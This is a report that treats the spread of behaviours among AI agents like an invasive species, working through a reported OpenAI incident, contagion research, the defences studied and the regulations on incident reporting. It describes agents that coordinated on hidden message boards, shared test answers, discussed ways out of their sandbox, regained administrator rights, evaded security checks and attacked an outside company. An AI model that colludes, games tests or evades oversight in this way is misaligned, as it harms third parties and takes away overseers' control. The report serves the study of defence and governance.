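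The second board also outlasted most of its users. A later group of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and adopted its system for signing messages. This reuse meets this report's definition of establishment better than anything on Moltbook did. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. The material worked much like a seed bank, because a newcomer that could read it could use it even if none of the earlier agents were still running.

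### What the outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their first main set of about 285 transcripts turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity by agents. They then received a much larger set and tested its coverage by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. They traced 99 to agents in the set, so their account of the board between 7 and 13 July is probably close to complete.

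The evidence is much less complete outside that week. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response, so most of the evidence for judging the response comes from the company that made the mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, although the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they noted it.

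Another weakness is that AI did most of the reading, because the transcripts were far too long for the three investigators. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some had lied. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had falsified, apparently only as small tests. These problems affect judgements about motives more than the large counts, but even the figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI classifier.

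### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also left messages outside its package store. On 4 September 2026 four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published evidence that the agents had used DSEwiki, a German website for programmers that anyone could edit. Reuters reports that the researchers found it in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

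The agents exchanged test answers and discussed ways round their restrictions. Counts of their posts range from 15,000 to 18,000. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they signed the posts with about 3,700 different names, but this isn't a count of agents, because an agent can use several names.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' wiki activity from 11 May, one day before the first note in the package store. A moderator cleaned up the site on 2 June, but the agents came back, made backup copies when pages disappeared, and produced about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. This clean-up failed for a similar reason to OpenAI's. The moderator, a volunteer, removed the messages but had no power to change the agents or their tasks.

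OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers also think a separate group of agents was responsible, because those agents had permission to use the web. If so, two groups of agents started building message boards within a day of each other. That fits with OpenAI's researchers telling Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. It also makes it less likely that everything that followed came from a single first note.

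Delimitation was incomplete. After researchers reported the German wiki, others soon found more sites. Reuters counted at least ten, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. OpenAI hadn't confirmed all of these, and some of the traces may belong to other companies' agents. OpenAI seems to have known about the German wiki before the researchers published. The researchers say that OpenAI employees visited it repeatedly after the posts began, according to CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board*. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. If it had done so earlier, the owners of other wikis could have checked their own sites.

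### What OpenAI changed

Since July, OpenAI has cut off most of its research systems' routes to the internet and put stronger barriers around the agents it considers risky. It is also adding decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them, like the scented traps that agencies use for moths. It now trains agents on how to treat messages from unverified channels. It also plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as enough reason on its own to alert senior staff, which would fix the failure of late May.

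The largest change is in surveillance. Software now reads the written reasoning and actions of agents in many more training runs and tests, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, whereas the run on 27 June continued by default. If a new board grew as fast as the main July board did at first, about 18 agents would join during the hour allowed for alerting and checking, far fewer than 1,200.

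OpenAI says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. The first test of the Australian weed questionnaire had the same weakness. A fairer test would be to plant a new kind of message channel and see whether the monitors detect it.

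In another experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software they have in its commercial products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that a simple precaution could have prevented much of the damage, as the short warning did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and it had left out these safeguards on purpose to measure what the models could do.

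On 16 September OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports of six other cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Most of that period came before the changes, so we can't judge from the number of cases whether the changes work.

OpenAI has since found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals much less about misbehaviour, Nolan reports. In the July incident, agents often wrote down exactly what they were doing and why, which gave a monitor that read their reasoning plenty of evidence. If newer agents write less of this down, monitors will have to rely more on the agents' actions, which OpenAI's older alerts picked up only after the behaviour had spread.

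## What can be done once removal has failed?

OpenAI could shut down its agents and lock away their model, but it couldn't remove everything they had written on other people's websites. Managers of invasive species often can't reach part of a population either, so they have to choose a goal other than removal.

### Choosing an aim

Besides eradication, managers can try to contain a pest, slow its spread or live with it.

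| Aim | What managers have to do | How long they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication | Remove every individual | Until the last survey |
| Containment | Destroy every colony that crosses a boundary | As long as they hold the boundary |
| Slowing the spread | Destroy many of the colonies ahead of the front | Until the pest has filled its range |
| Living with the pest | Protect particular crops, sites or species | Indefinitely, but only where the damage justifies it |

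According to IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers*, containment can work on land and in closed waters such as lakes, but management after establishment is largely ineffective in the sea and connected rivers. By analogy, containing an AI behaviour should be easier within a company's own systems, which are more like a lake, than in public text that anyone's agents can read, which is more like the sea.

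Cost matters too. Suppose an attempt at eradication costs *E* and succeeds with probability *p*, and long-term containment costs *C*. If the attempt fails, managers have to pay for containment as well, so its expected cost is *E* + (1 − *p*) × *C*. This is less than *C* when

*p* > *E*/*C*.

With the Australian estimates for a new mussel invasion in Darwin (*E* = A$42 million, *C* = A$273 million), eradication would be worth trying if it had more than about a 15% chance of success.

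Managers should give up on eradication when its chance of success no longer justifies the remaining cost, however much they have already spent. But they rarely know that chance, and people who have worked on a campaign for years tend to be hopeful about it. It helps to agree on warning signs in advance, such as an infestation boundary that keeps moving outwards or a pest that spreads faster than crews can treat it.

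### Slowing the spongy moth

The spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and other trees, escaped from an amateur entomologist in Massachusetts in the late 1860s. The state tried to eradicate it in the 1890s but stopped funding the effort in 1900, when moth numbers were low, and the population recovered. Following a trial earlier in the 1990s, federal and state governments have since 1999 run a programme called Slow the Spread, which aims to slow the moth's advance rather than stop it.

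The moth spreads short distances by itself, when young caterpillars drift on silk threads, and much further when people carry its eggs on firewood, vehicles or garden furniture. These longer jumps start small colonies ahead of the main front. The colonies grow and merge, which moves the front forward. The programme looks for them in a band roughly 100 km wide from North Carolina to the upper Midwest.

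Every year crews set tens of thousands of traps baited with an artificial version of the female's scent, typically about 2 km apart. Where they catch males, they set traps closer together to find the edges of the colony, and then treat it. On most of the treated land, aircraft spread the same scent over the trees so males can't find the females. Crews can also spray a bacterium that kills the caterpillars. They then trap again to see whether the treatment worked.

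Small colonies tend to die out because of the Allee effect. Females of the strain established in North America can't fly, and adults live only a week or two, so in a sparse colony many females never mate. Suppose each female that mates leaves two daughters that survive to adulthood. The colony grows only if more than half of the females mate. If 70% mate, 100 females leave 140 daughters. If the artificial scent reduces the share that mate to 40%, they leave only 80, and the next generation has even more trouble finding mates. Treatment therefore only has to push a colony below the critical size it needs to sustain itself. Many colonies are already below that size and disappear without treatment.

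The front used to advance by about 21 km a year. Under the programme it has averaged about 5 km, at a cost of roughly $10 million a year. At the slower rate, the moth would take about 20 years to reach a forest 100 km ahead of the front, instead of five. Economic analyses have put the benefits, nearly all from delaying damage, at three to four times the costs. The size of the effect is uncertain, because no comparable stretch of the front went untreated, and a fungus that kills the caterpillars has spread through the same forests since 1989. But the programme's logic is sound, and its aim is achievable.

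### Australia's fire ants

Red imported fire ants, which come from South America, have a painful sting and attack in swarms. Australia has been trying to eradicate them since 2001, when they turned up in western Brisbane and at the city's port. It succeeded at the port and against several later incursions elsewhere, but not against the main population around Brisbane.

GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026), a consultancy's review for the Queensland government, reports that governments had invested A$367 million by 2017, when they committed another A$411.4 million to a ten-year plan. It adds that four years into the plan, an independent review recommended stronger containment and more aggressive suppression. The aim was still eradication, which the independent review considered biologically feasible, according to a reply to a petition in the Queensland Parliament.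 The reply also acknowledges that mismanagement had contributed to the programme's problems.

According to AFDJ's *Fire ants in the spotlight with Federal Senate inquiry viewing funding failures*, the 2021 review estimated that eradication by 2032 would take at least A$200–300 million a year, but Australia's fire ant programme spent A$94 million in 2022–23. AAP's *Australia warned to wage all out war on fire ant menace* reports that governments have committed A$1.28 billion up to 2027, and that a Senate inquiry blamed stop-start funding for hampering the work.

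The Queensland Government (2026) says that the ants broke through containment lines and spread over more than 800,000 hectares under the previous government. It has an obvious reason to blame that government, but the programme is clearly in trouble. GHD rated it "amber", meaning that success appears feasible but significant problems need attention. The National Management Group (2025), which oversees the programme, reported that surveillance had improved but treatment was behind target, partly because of wet weather.

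The ants have also appeared far from Brisbane. In October 2026 officials restricted the movement of high-risk materials for kilometres around an infested logistics centre (*Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility*, The Queenslander, 2026). In November they announced a taskforce after finding that an infestation in western Sydney was larger than they had thought. *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that this colony has several queens, which makes it harder to remove.

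GHD's review can't be used to decide whether Australia should still aim for eradication, because its terms excluded the technical feasibility of eradication, its costs and benefits, and any alternatives. Yet in 2023 state auditors had recommended checking feasibility regularly, according to the National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *2023 Queensland Audit Office Audit* (2025). The decision depends heavily on what Australia would do instead. Six years of eradication work at A$300 million a year would cost A$1.8 billion, less than the A$2 billion that unchecked ants might cost the economy every year. Compared with doing nothing, even a small chance of eradication looks worthwhile. But if Australia could hold the ants where they are for A$100 million a year, containment would cost A$5 billion over 50 years, and eradication would need a 36% chance of success to be the better choice.

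The programme has probably also slowed the ants' spread, which is useful even if eradication fails. But managers who mainly want to delay a pest would concentrate on the edges of its range, as the spongy moth programme does, whereas to eradicate it they must eventually clear the centre too. An underfunded programme that attempts both may do neither well. GHD rated clearer thresholds for action as a critical need, and these should include a threshold for giving up on eradication.

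### Releasing an enemy

Managers who have to live with a pest sometimes release one of its natural enemies, a method called biological control. Its best-known failure is the cane toad. In 1935 Australian officials brought about 100 toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane, and by 1937 they had released about 62,000 young toads. The toads did little to the beetles, because the adults feed high on the plants and the larvae live underground. But they ate many other animals, and their poison killed native predators that tried to eat them. They have since spread across northern Australia, and nobody can remove them.

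Biological control has also worked very well. By the 1920s prickly pear, an American cactus, had overrun about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. Scientists imported fewer than 3,000 eggs of an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars eat the cactus from inside. After checking that the moth wouldn't eat crops, they released it, and within about seven years it had destroyed most of the infestation. The moth was safe there partly because Australia has no native cacti. People also released it in the Caribbean in the 1950s. It later reached Florida from there, and it now threatens native cacti in the United States.

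Some defences for AI agents resemble biological control in that they add a shared "cure" to agents' memories to displace infectious content. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) points out that cured agents may then keep retrieving the cure, much as infected ones kept retrieving the infection, so the range of material they draw on stays narrow. A cure that agents passed on by themselves would be riskier still. Developers should first test it on agents doing ordinary work, to see what else it suppresses, and make sure they can withdraw it.

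### The reproduction number of an AI behaviour

A developer that can't remove a behaviour can still try to make it die out by keeping its reproduction number below one. This number is roughly

*R* = contacts × adoption rate × share of adopters that pass it on.

The simpler formula given earlier combined the last two factors. Separating them helps, because different measures affect them.

Suppose each adopter is in contact with 10 clean agents, 30% of agents adopt the behaviour when somebody passes it to them, and half of all adopters pass it on. Then

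*R* = 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5,

and the behaviour spreads. Starting from one adopter, the tenth round would add about 58 new ones. If a warning halves the adoption rate, *R* falls to 0.75, and one adopter leads to an average of only three more before the behaviour dies out.

Here *R* has to fall by slightly more than a third, and lowering any of its three factors can achieve this. Cutting contacts from ten to six gives 0.9, and cutting all three factors by 15% gives 0.92. Several mild measures can therefore stop a behaviour that none of them would stop alone. Wu and colleagues point out that preventing agents from inventing bad behaviour, by contrast, makes outbreaks rarer but does not reduce their spread once they start.

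### Fewer contacts

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave one of six agents a false answer to pass on. The other five all ran on Grok 4.3. With two contacts, the first agent led an average of 0.67 others to adopt the answer, compared with 1.33 with four contacts and 1.67 with five. One third of contacts adopted it each time, as the formula assumes.

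The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how gullible agents are. Niu and colleagues told each agent how reliable its own information and its neighbour's were, and the agents always followed the more reliable source. The design therefore fixed the adoption rate at a third.

Agents with fewer contacts also have fewer chances to correct one another. In a theoretical example by Niu and colleagues, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right and take a majority vote with their contacts. They need 16 contacts each to be right 90% of the time. If each contact brings an average of 0.12 exposures and two thirds of exposed agents adopt an error, *R* is 16 × 0.12 × 2/3 = 1.28. Any network with enough contacts to reach 90% accuracy would then let the error keep spreading, so designers would have to lower the adoption rate first. At an adoption rate of one third, *R* would be 0.64,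 and they could keep all 16 contacts.

Limiting messages may be less disruptive than cutting links. If every agent can send only a fixed number of messages, an agent with more contacts sends fewer messages to each, and in this model *R* stays the same.

Other defences can also make agents worse at their work. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared four defences, including one that isolates agents from untrusted content, and found trade-offs between security and performance. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* tested how easily people could misuse teams of agents and found that the safest arrangement in one setting was the riskiest in another.

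### A lower adoption rate

The short warning in *Mind Viruses* stopped nearly all spread, but an earlier study shows that warnings can make agents less helpful. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them instructions that would cause an explosion. They compared two kinds of defence: a general safety instruction and a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. "Active" versions also encouraged agents to stop malicious instructions from spreading. In a separate test, the team sent agents odd but harmless requests.

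| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

The instructions prevented about half of the explosions but also made agents refuse many harmless requests. With one version of GPT-4o, acceptance of such requests fell from 92% to 17%. The active vaccine worked at least as well and had no measurable downside, perhaps because an example shows an agent more precisely what to refuse.

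The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of teamwork. Even so, developers should test a warning on useful requests as well as harmful ones before they give it to every agent.

Wu and colleagues propose training agents to check inherited plans against their original task and permissions, and to stop if they have already adopted a bad plan. This might work against behaviours that a warning about self-spreading text would not prevent, such as a cheating trick that agents copy from each other. But they haven't tested it and don't know how it would affect legitimate teamwork.

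### Fewer adopters that pass it on

An agent may adopt a behaviour and still not spread it. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded whether each failure came from the infected agent, which might never raise the matter, or from its partner, which might refuse. Their figures make it possible to separate the last two factors of *R*:

| Where the instruction was stored | Infected agent tried to pass it on | Partner adopted it, if asked | Overall success |
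|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file | 77% | 71% | 55% |
| Another file | 32% | 55% | 17% |

Moving the instruction out of the soul file more than halves the share of agents that try to pass it on, but has less effect on their partners' resistance. Giving agents work to do also helped, mainly because infected agents worked on their tasks and failed to spread the instruction. Locking soul files would remove the best habitat for such instructions, but agents could no longer use these files to record useful changes to how they work.

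Resetting agents' memories removes what they have stored, but occasional resets may achieve little. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a network in which each agent has five contacts per cycle and cleaned agents can be reinfected. If staff clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infected share settles at about 95–97% of all agents. To end the outbreak, they would have to clean between two thirds and four fifths of infected agents in every cycle. Resetting all agents at once is therefore much better than resetting them in turn, provided that staff also clear the shared files, but it deletes every useful note the agents had saved.

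A more selective approach lets the team keep working. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a system that replaces the agents it identifies as attackers but only corrects the messages of those they have infected. This depends on telling attackers from infected agents. Monitors can also work against some threats but not others. In Hagag and colleagues' tests, monitors that checked each action cut a compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points on one set of coding tasks but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded.

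If the behaviour is in a model's weights, resetting memory won't remove it. The developer has to retrain the model or withdraw it, as OpenAI did, and withdrawal also takes away everything useful the model could do. This would be excessive for a harmless habit. When OpenAI told its model not to mention goblins, it in effect chose to leave the habit in place and suppress it.

### When one copy is enough

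Slow the Spread can leave some moths alive because the survivors have trouble finding mates. Infectious text doesn't have this limitation, because a single copy in a forgotten file can restart the spread as soon as an agent reads it and passes it on.

In the model by Boucekkine and colleagues, any remnant of a population without an Allee effect tends to grow back, so control has to continue indefinitely unless it removes every individual.

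A small outbreak can still die out by chance. In the example with *R* = 1.5, half of all adopters never try to pass the behaviour on, and some that try persuade no one. If contacts decide independently, a single adopter has about a 31% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. But if ten agents each find a leftover copy and adopt the behaviour, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of them starts a lasting outbreak. Clearing nine copies out of ten helps, but scarcity doesn't put the remaining copy at a disadvantage, as it would a moth. It is safer to get *R* below one and keep it there, so that leftover copies cause only short outbreaks.

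Some AI behaviours probably have an Allee effect. A joint attack may need many agents to pool what they find, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, and some of OpenAI's agents justified joining the attack on Hugging Face by noting that their peers were doing it. Breaking up a group like this could stop the behaviour even if a few adopters remained. Developers could check by starting closed trials with one, five and twenty adopters. If each adopter wins over more agents when there are other adopters, there may be a critical group size to get below. If a lone adopter wins over just as many, developers should assume that any copy they miss can bring the behaviour back.

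## Who may act before harm is proved, and who pays?

A company can pause or reset its own agents at any time, but stopping an invasion usually means interfering with other people's property or business, which requires legal authority. In Darwin, the cabinet had to change the law before officials could close the private marinas where the mussels were. Many biosecurity agencies now hold such powers in advance, and some also have agreements about who pays for a response. Governments have written some reporting rules for AI, but very few comparable powers or agreements.

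### Acting on incomplete evidence

Import restrictions are especially contentious because a country can use them to protect its farmers from competition as well as from pests. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have therefore agreed to limit them. Under the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a country may restrict imports to protect people, animals or plants, but it may not keep a restriction without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 provides the exception, which Lang (2008), in *SPS Provisional Measures*, calls an exemption. A country that relies on it has to meet four conditions:

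- The scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The country bases its measure on the information that is available, such as what other countries do.
- It looks for the evidence needed for a more objective assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

So a country may act first, but it has to keep investigating while the restriction lasts.

The first condition is narrower than it sounds, as a dispute between Japan and the United States over apples showed. Fire blight is a bacterial disease that can kill apple and pear trees. To keep it out, Japan had required tests and a 500-metre buffer zone around the orchards since 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Taken to Task on Apple Restrictions*. The WTO ruled against Japan in July 2003, mainly because Japan lacked evidence that ripe, healthy-looking apples could carry the disease to a new orchard. An appeal failed that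 November.

Japan also argued that Article 5.7 covered its rules, because scientists couldn't rule out infection. The judges held that evidence is "insufficient" under that article only if there is too little of it for an adequate risk assessment. Prevost (2005) points out that this was the first case to address the term's meaning. There was plenty of evidence on fire blight, which people had studied and dealt with for 200 years. A country can't use Article 5.7 just because some doubt remains about a well-studied disease.

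Japan cut the buffer zone to 10 metres but kept other requirements, and the WTO ruled against it again in 2005. FreightWaves' *WTO panel sides with U.S. against Japanese apple import restrictions* gives an American estimate that exports would have been worth $143.4 million a year without the restrictions, though the United States had an interest in a high figure. Still, the case shows that an unjustified restriction can last for over a decade even when rules forbid it.

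A new behaviour spreading among AI agents would easily meet the first condition, since nobody knows how often such behaviours do harm. An AI regulator would find the third condition harder to meet, because the companies it regulates hold most of the evidence.

### Powers to enter, seize and destroy

A country can act within its own borders on weaker evidence than the EU requires to add a species to its prohibited list. New Zealand's Biosecurity Act 1993 gives officials powers against any "unwanted organism". An organism qualifies if a designated senior official believes it is capable, or potentially capable, of causing unwanted harm, even if no one has shown that it has caused any.

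Inspectors can enter land at any reasonable time to look for the organism, though they need consent or a warrant to enter a home. They can seize suspect goods and have them treated or destroyed. If they have reasonable grounds to suspect the organism is on a farm, they can declare the farm a restricted place, after which nobody may move animals or other specified goods off it without permission. Since 2017 officials have used these powers to cull well over 100,000 cattle in a campaign against *Mycoplasma bovis*, a bacterium that causes udder infections and pneumonia.

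The same law requires people to tell the ministry, as soon as practicable, about anything that appears to be an organism not normally seen in New Zealand. They don't need to work out first whether it is dangerous.

### Sharing the cost

A response can stall if governments and farmers argue over who pays after a pest arrives. Australia tries to agree on this beforehand. Plant Health Australia's *Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed* describes a legally binding agreement, in force since October 2005, between the national government, every state and territory, and the main plant industries. The deed divides pests into four categories by who would benefit from their removal.

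| Category | Who benefits | Governments pay | Industry pays | Industry's part of a A$10 million response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | 100% | 0% | Nothing |
| 2 | Mostly the public | 80% | 20% | A$2 million |
| 3 | Mostly growers, but the public too | 50% | 50% | A$5 million |
| 4 | Almost entirely growers | 20% | 80% | A$8 million |

A pest that threatens native forests would go in the first category, and one that only makes a single crop more expensive to grow would go in the fourth. The national government can pay an industry's share at first and recover it later through a levy on the industry's produce. Governments and the affected industries decide together whether to attempt eradication and how much to spend, which gives those who pay a say but can slow the decision.

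### Why governments compensate owners

Under the deed, growers can also claim for certain losses the response causes, such as crops that officials destroy. New Zealand's law goes further. Compensation is meant to leave owners no better or worse off than people whose property officials didn't touch. Owners who broke biosecurity rules get nothing, and losses the pest caused before officials stepped in aren't covered.

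Fairness is one reason to pay, but the practical reason is to make early reporting worthwhile. Suppose a grower notices strange spots on a crop worth *D*. If the grower reports them, officials destroy the crop and pay back a share *c* of its value. If the grower keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that officials find the pest anyway. They then destroy the crop without compensation and impose a fine *F*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

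(1 − *c*) × *D* < *q* × (*D* + *F*).

If the crop is worth $100,000, the chance of discovery is 30% and there is no fine, silence costs the grower $30,000 on average. Compensation then has to exceed 70% of the crop's value for reporting to leave the grower better off. A $50,000 fine raises the average cost of silence to $45,000, which lowers that threshold to 55%. Penalties for hiding a pest can therefore partly replace payments for reporting it, but only if officials have a reasonable chance of finding out. This calculation leaves out the damage the pest would do to the crop, which makes reporting more attractive, and the customers a grower may lose by reporting, which makes it less attractive.

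Some evidence suggests that farmers respond to such incentives. In the American campaign against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, officials confirmed more cases when compensation was high relative to the market price. Higher payments may have encouraged farmers to report the disease, but they may also have made some farmers less careful about keeping it out. The evidence for plants is weaker. Plant Health Australia says the deed has significantly increased the country's capacity to respond, but that doesn't show whether growers report sooner.

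### What AI companies have to report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly the scale of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

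The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a company loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm, where such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

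The fourth kind is the only one that could apply to a behaviour spreading harmlessly inside a company. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that OpenAI's incident did not meet this test, because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less sure that the exclusion applies. They point out that OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, and hadn't designed the evaluation to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. The wording of the law supports their reading. Besides, the first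 message board appeared during training, where the exclusion for evaluations would be hard to invoke.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later outside investigation found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That strengthens the case for deception. But the last requirement is still a serious obstacle, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A company with a message board full of test answers but no break-in could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report.

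New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it this year, and it now uses the same definition as California (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). However, it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Illinois has also adopted the definition, in SB 315.

The difference between the deadlines could matter a great deal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs, including the alert on 27 June. If that alert had counted as a reportable incident, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face peaked, and California's would have been 12 July, the day after the peak.

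Both states also require the largest developers to submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal a spreading behaviour only if the company had assessed it. They could also arrive too late, since only 60 days separated the first note in OpenAI's package store from the peak of the attack.

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the code leaves the criteria for a reportable incident unclear.

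The bigger uncertainty is whether these duties apply to a model that is still in the laboratory. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and regulators could have a stronger case if it was already on the market.

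OpenAI reported the takeover of the German wiki to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a spokesperson wouldn't reveal when OpenAI filed the report. The report shows that the EU's system can produce information about agents that misuse a message channel, but not whether OpenAI had to submit it or did so in time to help anyone.

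Arnold and Llerena want the law to require companies to report information that is likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and failures of safety measures. That would bring AI regulation closer to New Zealand's rule about unfamiliar organisms. To limit the burden, they suggest that companies send a short notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem. Companies could report less urgent cases in batches, without names.

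### Who can order a halt

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over AI developers on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

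None of this requires the Commission to wait for proof of harm. But "restrict, withdraw or recall" refers to a model's availability on the market, and a training run inside a company isn't on the market. Whether the Commission could stop such a run depends on the same research exemption that makes reporting uncertain.

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic may provide an answer. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The office was asking advanced developers, among other things, whether their test environments were secure. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes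 loom*, reports that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission would say only that it was studying the replies. People familiar with the matter suggested that it might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this.

American officials have less authority. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure, and neither lets the office that receives reports stop a training run. Even if an official had known everything OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June, the official could have done little except ask them to stop.

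Congress is considering several bills that would change this. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). It is the American proposal closest to New Zealand's restricted places.

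Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three broader proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act and since revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. This approval would come too late to stop a behaviour from spreading in training, unless the regulator also monitored models before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see such a behaviour as it spread, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

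None of these proposals is law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

In the meantime, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have made voluntary promises under an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January. An auditor might well notice an unauthorised message board and could advise the company to stop, but the accord gives no official the legal power to make it stop.

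| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a company report spread that has done no outside harm? | Who could order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Disputed for unreleased models | The Commission for models on the market; disputed for internal ones |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only for deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No state official |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | No state official |
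| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal duty | Only the company |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Not law | Depends on the final text | A new federal regulator could block dangerous models |

### Who would pay for an AI response

A developer that halts its agents today bears the cost of the lost work. Outsiders usually have to pay for their own defence and repairs, unless the developer helps or a court orders it to. Hugging Face had to shut the agents out itself, and a volunteer cleaned up the German wiki. No shared fund exists for these costs.

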